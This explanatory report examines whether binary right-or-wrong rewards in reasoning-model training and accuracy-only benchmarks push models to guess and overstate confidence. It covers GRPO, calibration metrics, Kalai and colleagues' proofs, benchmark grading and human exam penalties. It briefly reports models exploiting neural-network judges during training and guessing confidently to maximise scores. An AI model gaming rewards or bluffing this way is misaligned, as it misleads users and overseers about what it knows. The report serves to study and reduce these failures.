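# Guessing incentives and overconfidence in reasoning models trained on right-or-wrong rewards

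## Right-or-wrong rewards, abstention and calibration

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers build these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Most public tests that rank finished models use the same scoring. Some researchers suspect that it teaches models to guess and to present their guesses as certain.

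OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. If the model has no information and guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while saying that it does not know is certain to score zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 10 points and give about 3,640 false birthdays, while a model that always abstains would score no points and give no false birthdays. A scoreboard that shows only the share of correct answers would rank the guessing model higher.

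The gap is wider on multiple-choice tests. If two models can each solve 60 of 100 four-option questions, and one guesses on the other 40 while the other leaves them blank, the guesser should score about 70 points with about 30 wrong answers, while the other scores 60 with none wrong. Under this scoring, a guess can gain a point but not lose one, so the model that abstains can at best tie. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article.

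### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model step by step to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. None of this text is labeled true or false. The model learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like whether or not it learns the date.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer supplies example prompts with good replies, and the model learns to imitate them. In preference training, which follows, people or a model standing in for them compare replies to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented training recipe, traces this two-step sequence to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a program or an answer key to judge replies,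 was added later. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes fine-tuning as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgment against a program such as a unit test.

Commercial developers disclose little about their training pipelines, but the Allen Institute for AI has published one in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then two much shorter stages on selected material and long documents, then fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. For the larger model, pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days, and the last three stages together took about 9. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, share the same base model, and both went through RLVR. A non-reasoning model may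 therefore also have been trained on right-or-wrong rewards, so comparing it with its reasoning counterpart doesn't necessarily show the effect of those rewards.

The order of training stages can also vary. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on examples.

### One step of RLVR

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a machine can check the result, whereas an essay or a piece of medical advice has no comparable answer key. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on that model and its successor, the model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided using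 a neural network to judge these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

In each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at one question end in the right number. Those 4 score 1, the other 12 score 0, and the average is 0.25. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with that average and adjusts the model to make the 4 attempts above it more probable and the 12 below it less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the question has no effect on the step. In the example, an attempt that ended in "I don't know" would be one of the 12, with the same score as a wrong number.

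The check covers the final answer only. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so an attempt that stumbles on the right number through a faulty argument counts for as much as a sound derivation. (The actual reward had a second part, for keeping reasoning and answer in their proper places, so "1 or 0" simplifies a little.)

Training on right-or-wrong rewards is very effective at raising accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT wrote in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning relied on a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *RL-ARC*, which proposed a different reward in October 2026, still describes the binary one as a standard choice.

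### Errors, abstentions and hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. An abstention is a reply that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't know" or a statement that the question cannot be answered. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the term more broadly to include refusals on grounds of harm, which are unrelated to uncertainty. The survey also describes partial abstention, where a model declines to answer but then offers a guess. Graders have to decide how to classify such replies, and their decision can change the results.

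Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. The two add up to 100% only if the model never abstains. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, the older model got about 24% right and the newer one about 46%.

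OpenAI treats the error rate in this test as the hallucination rate. That is reasonable for short questions with blunt replies, but an error is not always a hallucination. If the correct year is 1912, "Probably 1911, though I am not at all sure" is an error, but it hardly presents a falsehood as fact.

### Calibration, with a worked example

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that gets 30% of questions right and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated.

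The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Here is an invented case with 100 answers and three bins:

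| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below one third) | 20 | 20% | 30% (6 right) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 30 | 60% | 50% (15 right) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High (above two thirds) | 50 | 90% | 70% (35 right) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. The model's average confidence is 67% and it is right 56% of the time, so it is overconfident by 11 points on average. The ECE is higher because the model is underconfident in the low bin, which adds to the ECE but reduces the average overconfidence.

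Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report a variant of the ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which would give 0.13 here. One reason they offer is that the ECE can fall during training merely because accuracy rises. Their variant only partly fixes this. If a model always gives 95% confidence, both measures drop from 0.45 to 0.15 as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

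A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table had attached 56% to each of its 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish one answer from another. Something close to this happens in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared measures of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. After a statistical correction, the models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for agreement among repeated samples. But the stated confidence clustered around the overall success rate, and it was only about half as good as agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones.

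For this reason, careful studies report other metrics besides the ECE. One is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

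### Three ways to measure a model's uncertainty

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the same company, for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. The example holds three separate observations about uncertainty:

- whether the model answers at all (it did, every time)
- how sure it says it is (it gave bare dates with no hint of doubt)
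- how much its answers vary when the same question goes in repeatedly (completely, in this case)

The last of these is possible because language models normally generate text partly at random. Researchers may sample ten answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy.

The evidence is that the three often disagree. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Separately, they let the models answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The stated confidence and the choices were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.07). Confidence was 90 or more in 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies, yet in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. These models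 have at most 7 billion parameters and none is a reasoning model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

Frontier models show a mismatch in the opposite direction. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the models kept answering under heavy penalties for error, even when their stated confidence called for abstention.

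Stated confidence is still informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in four models it helped predict which questions the model would decline. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in models without extended reasoning, reported confidence follows the later choice to answer or abstain more closely than it follows correctness. In the same experiments, every model abstained more often on questions it had earlier got wrong, so abstention carries some information about correctness. The safest reading is that the measures overlap but are not interchangeable, so a training method that worsens one may leave the others unchanged.

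In this literature, "confidence" can also mean the probability a model assigns to the text it produces, which Ma and colleagues list alongside stated confidence and agreement among samples. Users never see this probability, and a rise in it is not the same as a rise in stated confidence.

### The claim in two parts

Developers, customers and journalists compare models by accuracy. Of two models with equal knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will rank higher than the one that abstains. This gives developers a reason to build and release models that guess. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations affect models only through the people who decide what to train and which version to release.

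The second part concerns training, where the score changes the model at every step. Damani and colleagues point out that the binary reward is the same for a lucky guess as for an answer the model had good reason to give, and the same for an abstention as for a mistake. They conclude that it encourages overconfident guessing.

The selection argument follows almost directly from the scoring rule, and the open question is how strongly developers respond to the incentive. The training argument is a prediction about what a learning process does, and it could fail even if the selection argument holds. If a model never abstains during training, the reward has no abstentions to discourage. Practice on mathematics problems with definite answers might improve a model's mathematics without changing how it answers questions about birthdays. The binary reward also doesn't depend on the confidence a model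 states, so it puts no direct pressure on that number in either direction. Any upward drift in stated confidence during RLVR would be a side effect, and only experiments can establish whether it happens.

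## The argument that accuracy scoring makes guessing optimal

The formal core of the selection argument comes from a preprint that Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech released in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* the following April as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The central theorems are nearly the same in both versions. The revision mainly reworked the proposed remedy, added an experiment and strengthened a statement about how developers use scores.

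### No abstention is ever the best reply

Take one question and list every plausible reply to it, abstentions included. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every reply either 0 or 1, gives 1 to at least one reply, and gives 0 to every abstention. The test-taker doesn't know which reply earns the point but has beliefs about it, in the form of a probability for each possible grader. Observation 1 is that, whatever those beliefs are, no abstention has the highest expected score. Write R for the list of replies, A for the abstentions among them and g(r) for the grade of reply r. Then

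A ∩ argmax<sub>r ∈ R</sub> E[g(r)] = ∅,

where the expectation runs over the test-taker's beliefs about the grader.

An abstention always scores 0. Every binary grader gives 1 to at least one reply on the list, so the replies' probabilities of being correct must add up to at least 1. Because the list is finite, at least one reply has a probability above zero, and any such reply has a higher expected score than an abstention. For a birthday, the most likely date on the list is such a reply, even if the test-taker has never heard of the person.

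The proof assumes that some available reply is correct. Suppose someone asks for the name of Napoleon's third wife, who did not exist. If the grader gives 0 to every reply, guessing and abstaining score the same. If the grader gives the point to "that question has no answer", abstaining scores higher. Some tests contain such questions. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias with many questions whose listed correct answer is that nobody can tell.

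The result also doesn't establish how large the incentive is, and for a stranger's birthday it is tiny. Nor does it show that a model should sound certain. A grader that looks only for the date gives "September 10" and "possibly September 10, but I'm guessing" the same mark. The model has an incentive to drop the hedge only if the grader gives no credit for hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues describe binary evaluations as working this way, but the formal result covers only full abstentions. Observation 1 is therefore an argument about guessing, and it supports the claim about overconfidence only if we also assume that graders deny credit for hedged answers.

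### Why there is something left to guess

Observation 1 would hardly matter if models were sure of everything, and the other half of the theory explains why they can't be. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from other facts in the data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often the next question will concern a fact missing from the training data, using the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact theorem lowers this bound slightly or substantially, depending on the amount of data. The reduction for birthdays is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about 2 with a hundred million. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*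 proves the theorem using the fact that training data carry no information about an unseen birthday, so the correct date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. National capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, as pretraining tends to make it. Replies that it gives high probability must appear in its output about as often as in the training text. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it fails this condition. Later training could therefore turn these errors into abstentions if it rewarded abstaining.

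### What a penalty for errors changes

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the probability of being right is p, an answer is worth on average

p − (1 − p)L

points. This is more than the zero for abstaining when p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L). The right-hand side is the threshold t. Here it is for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use in *Nature*, with the expected score for two answers of different reliability:

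| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Expected score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, as in Observation 1. With a penalty of 9, a model needs nine right answers for every wrong one to match the score of a model that never answers.

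The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. Its formula for the penalty, t/(1 − t), gives 3 at that threshold and 2 at a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct value of 3.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t = 0.75, answering makes sense only with a better than 75% chance of being right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the one with negative marks, so 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prefer the version without negative marks because they find it easier to understand.

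The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) deals with pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. The best policy is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for an error relative to that for a rejection. The *Nature* version credits Chow for using error penalties to control abstention, but the preprint did not cite Chow's paper.

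### From confidence targets to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues add to Chow's rule mostly by proposing where to put the penalty. Test designers have usually applied penalties during scoring, without telling the model. This is a problem because no single penalty suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. A model tuned to abstain below 50% confidence will answer too often for a grader who deducts 9 points for an error, while one tuned to abstain below 90% will abstain too often for a grader who deducts nothing.

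The preprint proposed ending each question with an "explicit confidence target". This sentence gives the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. For t = 0, it would tell the model to make its best guess, as in an exam. The best policy at every threshold is then to answer when the probability of being right exceeds t and abstain otherwise. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration, though the sentence that defines it has the inequality reversed. Behavioural calibration is easier to audit than stated confidence because the auditor only has to count right and wrong answers at each threshold. The preprint acknowledges that Wu and colleagues had already put explicit penalties into prompts in 2025.

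The *Nature* version uses the term "open rubric" for the same idea, meaning any question that makes clear how errors and abstentions are scored. It also adds an experiment with four commercial models, in which a simple consistency check lowered scores under ordinary accuracy scoring but raised them when the prompt stated the rubric.

Both versions recommend including the rubric in benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, and not only in separate hallucination tests. One test that rewards abstention carries little weight in an average with many that punish it. The *Nature* version concedes that questions without a stated rubric are more realistic, since users seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could therefore do well when the rubric is stated and still guess in everyday use.

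### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

How far the theory applies depends on how many important tests use binary grading. Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two compile existing benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Capabilities has five and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard has six, with three in common, so together they cover eight distinct benchmarks. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are each built around their own test.

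| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following precise writing instructions | Check of each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Score from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |
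| BBH | 23 hard reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | Tests run on the repaired code | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for an abstention. (IFEval combines several right-or-wrong checks into one score.) The exception, WildBench, does little to discourage guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the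 rubric's wording and did not test how the WildBench grader scores abstentions.

Using language models as graders can add another incentive to guess, even in mathematics, because they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is unusual in reporting calibration error as well as accuracy, and the error was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

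The *Nature* version keeps the ten benchmarks and the verdict on each. It also keeps the access dates, so the survey was ten months old when it was published. Ten tests are a small sample, chosen for prominence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". The choice is still reasonable, because the argument is about the scores people look at. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on most of the same tests.

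### From optimal to learned

Observation 1 describes which replies maximize a score, not how any model behaves. The preprint assumes that the test-taker knows the grading is binary, but a deployed model usually has no information about how its answer will be graded. The incentive can therefore affect the model only through developers' choices or the training reward.

The *Nature* version makes a bolder claim about developers' choices than the preprint, which said that optimizing models for these benchmarks "may therefore foster hallucinations". In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the selection of data, architectures and algorithms. They offer no measurement of this. Three of the four worked at OpenAI and were well placed to know, but outsiders can't check the claim. The benchmark tables in model cards show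 that developers care about accuracy, but they don't show how often developers rejected a more careful model because its accuracy was lower.

The theory supports the training route even less. Neither version analyses reinforcement learning with a binary reward. The survey covers evaluations, and the theorem covers a test-taker who already maximizes expected score. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala observed that current evaluations penalize "I don't know" as much as an error, then concluded that post-training does too. In RLVR, a binary reward does penalize the two equally, but that doesn't show that the model learns the policy the reward favours.

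The birthday example shows that guessing can be optimal under a binary reward even when training rarely reinforces it. Suppose GRPO makes 16 attempts at a stranger's birthday, of which 15 are guesses spread evenly over the year and one is an abstention. The chance that any guess is right is about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, all 16 attempts score 0 and the question has no effect on the model. The binary reward therefore seldom discourages abstention on questions where the model knows nothing, though it regularly does so on questions the model sometimes gets right. For RLVR to produce false birthdays, a habit of answering would have to spread from the questions the model sometimes gets right to those where it knows nothing, and Observation 1 gives no reason to think that it will or won't.

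Experiments with other rewards show that the way a reward treats abstention affects a model's behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. The researchers trained it with a reward of 1 for answering correctly or explicitly expressing uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PoPQA, a factual test, and on 27.5% in GPQA. It also answered 40.2% of the PoPQA questions it still attempted correctly, up from 22.3%, so it was mostly dropping questions that it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect across several models. The size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards cut wrong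 answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

These results support the general idea that models respond to what is rewarded. The first also shows that training doesn't always produce the best policy. The reward gave as much credit for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer, so a model that expressed uncertainty every time would have had a perfect score, but Qwen3-8B still answered 45% of the PoPQA questions. If training can fall that far short of the best policy when the reward favours abstention, it may also fall short when the reward favours guessing. Neither result establishes why Qwen3-8B rarely abstained to begin with.

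### Objections

Some critics conclude that scoring can't be the cause of hallucination, because language models made things up before these leaderboards existed. Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, argues that hallucination is built in because developers train models to produce fluent language, not valid statements. Abbott compares the models to a 3D printer, which can make intricate objects but can't test whether they suit their purpose.

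Much of this agrees with the theory. Kalai and colleagues also trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining, and they use scoring to explain why it persists through the later stages meant to remove it. Abbott's objection does apply to the preprint's abstract, which attributes hallucination entirely to procedures that reward guessing. Abbott and the preprint also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. The preprint's counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. This proves that hallucination is not logically inevitable, though such a system is hardly a language model. OpenAI's article on the work adds that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while Kalai and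 colleagues point out that a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter review, identifies that judgment as the weak point. Its example reverses an old riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car accident, the surgeon refuses to operate on "my son", and the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the reversed version the mother dies, so the surgeon is simply the father, but models that have seen the original many times give elaborate wrong answers. A penalty would not help much here, because the threshold rule relies on the model's own estimate of being right, and that estimate is wrong. Better scoring can remove only the errors that a model has some sign of. The preprint lists unfamiliar questions as a separate source of error and doesn't try to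 explain them by scoring.

Another objection is that users may not want abstentions. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare replies for preference training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. A developer who ignored every leaderboard could therefore still train a model to bluff. Kalai and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which rank a wrong answer below no answer, and they credit preference training with reducing hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Both effects could be real, since a model can repeat fewer popular myths and still sound surer about obscure dates. But if raters do prefer confident replies, new benchmark rubrics would not remove that incentive to bluff.

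OpenAI argues that rising accuracy won't make the problem disappear, because accuracy will never reach 100%. Whatever a model's size or its search and reasoning abilities, some real questions have no answer that anyone can determine. This argument works for a birthday that no source records, since a correct date exists and a guess might match it. It is weaker for questions with no correct answer at all, which the proof of Observation 1 excludes. If the grader gives every response to such a question 0, guessing gains nothing.

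Finally, developers are free to ignore accuracy, as OpenAI accepts when it says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In its view, though, a developer who alone makes its models more cautious will rank lower, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change for everyone. The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that competing companies would adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' flaws. The argument also suits OpenAI, since it shifts part of the responsibility from the companies that train models to the tests they share. Kalai and colleagues declare three authors' employment at OpenAI as a competing interest. This does not affect the proof, but it is a reason to want outside evidence on how much accuracy rankings constrain developers. OpenAI's release of the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that the constraint is not absolute, though the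 model lost only two points of accuracy on one test.

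## What exams with penalties for wrong answers show about human guessing

Kalai and colleagues liken language models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. They also cite exams that deducted points for errors as a precedent for penalties in AI benchmarks. Examiners have used such deductions for about a century, so there is much evidence on how people respond to them. But most exam penalties were much smaller than those proposed for models, and examiners adopted them for a different reason.

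### The arithmetic of formula scoring

The usual method is called formula scoring. If each question has k options, a student with R right answers and W wrong ones receives

R − W/(k − 1)

points, and blanks count for nothing. The SAT, the American college admissions test, used to have five options per question, so an error cost a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on five questions will on average get one right, for 1 point, and four wrong, for a loss of 4 × 1/4 = 1 point. A blind guess is therefore worth 0, the same as a blank. If the student can rule out one option, the chance of being right rises to 1/4, and the guess is worth

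1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4) = 1/16

of a point. With two options ruled out it is worth 1/6 of a point, and with three, 3/8.

Newspapers and students called the SAT's deduction for wrong answers a guessing penalty. The blog Math with Bad Drawings objected in *The lesson I learned from hating on the SAT's guessing policy* (2014) that the College Board, which runs the SAT, never used the term. Nobody marking the test can tell a lucky guess from a reasoned answer. The deduction only cancels the average gain from blind guessing, so a student with any real clue to the answer should still guess.

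A penalty of 1/(k − 1) sets the confidence threshold for answering at 1/k, or 20% on the old SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% for language models. Under the old SAT rule, a student who has ruled out one option gains an average of 1/16 of a point by guessing. The same guess would lose an average of half a point with a penalty of 1 point, and 6.5 points with a penalty of 9.

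The difference is even larger for questions without listed options. A birthday has 365 possible answers, so formula scoring would deduct 1/364 of a point for a wrong one and set the confidence threshold for answering at about 0.3%. That would do almost nothing to discourage invented birthdays. A penalty large enough to make a model abstain when it is 60% sure needs a different justification, such as the harm a wrong answer does.

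Some exams don't follow the standard formula. The AMC, a series of American mathematics contests, awards points for blanks, according to a commenter who gives its rule on a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles in the standardized test* (2026). *Situational judgment test as an additional tool in a medical admission test* describes an entrance exam that deducts a point for each error. The table compares these exams' thresholds with those of the old SAT and of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take in individual subjects. The old AP deductions come from College Explorations (2010), a blog on college admissions.

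| Exam | Options | Points for right / blank / wrong | Chance that a blind guess is right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, before 2016 | 5 | 1 / 0 / −1/4 | 20% | 20% |
| AP, before 2011, four-option questions | 4 | 1 / 0 / −1/3 | 25% | 25% |
| AMC | 5 | 6 / 1.5 / 0 | 20% | 25% |
| Medical admission test, science questions | 4 | 2 / 0 / −1 | 25% | 33% |
| Medical admission test, text comprehension | 4 | 5 / 0 / −1 | 25% | 17% |

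Of these exams, the medical test is the closest to what Kalai and colleagues have in mind. Its designers wanted to discourage guessing and to have applicants assess their own knowledge critically, because doctors must. An applicant with a 40% chance of being right on a science question should still answer. In the text comprehension part, where a right answer earns 5 points, even a blind guess gains half a point on average, so the penalty doesn't discourage guessing.

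### Why some exams dropped the penalty

The College Board stopped deducting points for wrong answers on AP exams in May 2011, according to its revised scoring worksheet for an older English exam (College Board, 2010). It still tells students that wrong answers don't lose points. Its reasons for the change were mostly practical. In the announcement, which Diamond Bar High School in California reposted, the College Board said that both scoring methods were valid and that the growth of the program required more versions of each exam. A College Board representative told Silver Chips, a high school newspaper, that counting only right answers would make it easier to compare the difficulty of different versions.

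According to Education Week (2014), the College Board's redesign of the SAT aimed to remove "extraneous test-taking strategies" so that students could give their best answer without worrying about a deduction for getting it wrong. The redesign also cut the answer options from five to four.

Chile dropped the deduction for wrong answers from its university admission test in 2014, on the recommendation of the consulting firm Pearson. Chile's Council of Rectors wanted to measure applicants' knowledge without the added pressure of deciding whether to skip questions. Both the College Board and the Council were concerned that scores partly reflected how students handled the rule. Neither they nor Pearson cited a failure to reduce guessing as a reason for dropping the penalty.

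Other exams kept some form of penalty. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE and NEET, the entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and GATE, the entrance exam for graduate study in engineering.

Now that the penalty is gone, a blind guess on a four-option question is worth a quarter of a point on average, so students who are running out of time should stop reading and fill in the remaining bubbles at random. Gelman proposes giving a quarter of a point for each blank instead. Students would then get the average score from guessing without having to fill in bubbles they haven't thought about. His proposal works the same way as the credit for abstention that Kalai and colleagues prefer in the *Nature* version of their work, with the threshold set at 25%.

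People may respond differently to credit for blanks and deductions for errors, even though the two are mathematically interchangeable. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, from Yoella Bereby-Meyer's laboratory, reports three experiments on whether the framing of a scoring rule affects the tendency to guess. Participants imagined taking a test and indicated how certain they would need to be before answering. The experiments are based on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses and gains differently, so losing a point may affect them differently from not gaining one.

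### People respond to the rule

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 men and women in the Boston area practice questions from the SAT history test, and penalized wrong answers for only some of them. Without a penalty, every participant answered every question, which is the best strategy according to Observation 1. With a penalty, some participants skipped questions, and they scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

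An accident in Chile gives similar evidence from a real exam. Before Chile stopped deducting points for wrong answers, 439 students at one test site were mistakenly told that errors on the language test would not lower their scores. The Council of Rectors' *Liceo de San Bernardo* reports that they left significantly fewer questions blank than would be expected. The council compared them with earlier candidates from the same district and site, and with students in two classrooms at the same school who had received the correct instructions. All the students taking the test that year faced the same questions, so the different instructions are the likely cause, although they were not assigned at random. The size of the effect is unknown because the council gave no omission rates.

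### They also leave too many blanks

People respond to penalties, but not optimally. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, paid 24 British undergraduates to take three general-knowledge tests, each with 26 true-or-false questions. The students had to answer every question and put each answer in one of two columns. An answer under "go for points" earned 1 point if right and lost 1 if wrong, while an answer under "guess" did not affect the score. The researchers could therefore see how the students would have scored if their guesses had counted.

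After each test, the researchers calculated what share of answers each student should have put under "guess" to get the highest score. The average was 12%, but the students had put 32% there and scored an average of 0.43 points per question. When the researchers told them the right number and had them re-sort the same answers, the average score rose to 0.48. If every answer had counted, it would have been 0.45, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 0.43.

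An earlier classroom study by two of the three researchers found the same tendency. Psychology students left out 25% of their answers on three exams when leaving out 10% would have been best, and the gap stayed about the same from the first exam to the last. This evidence is less clear because students earned a small bonus for correct answers they had left out, and the first exam had a harsher penalty than the others. Both may have encouraged caution.

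Experience alone did little to correct the problem. The classroom students saw their scores and the correct answers after the first two exams, yet they were still too cautious on the third. In the true-or-false experiment, even telling students the best number after each test did not improve their first attempt at the next one. But in a later experiment with four-option questions, students used the best number from their first test to re-sort their answers on the second, and were then more likely to sort well on a third test without help.

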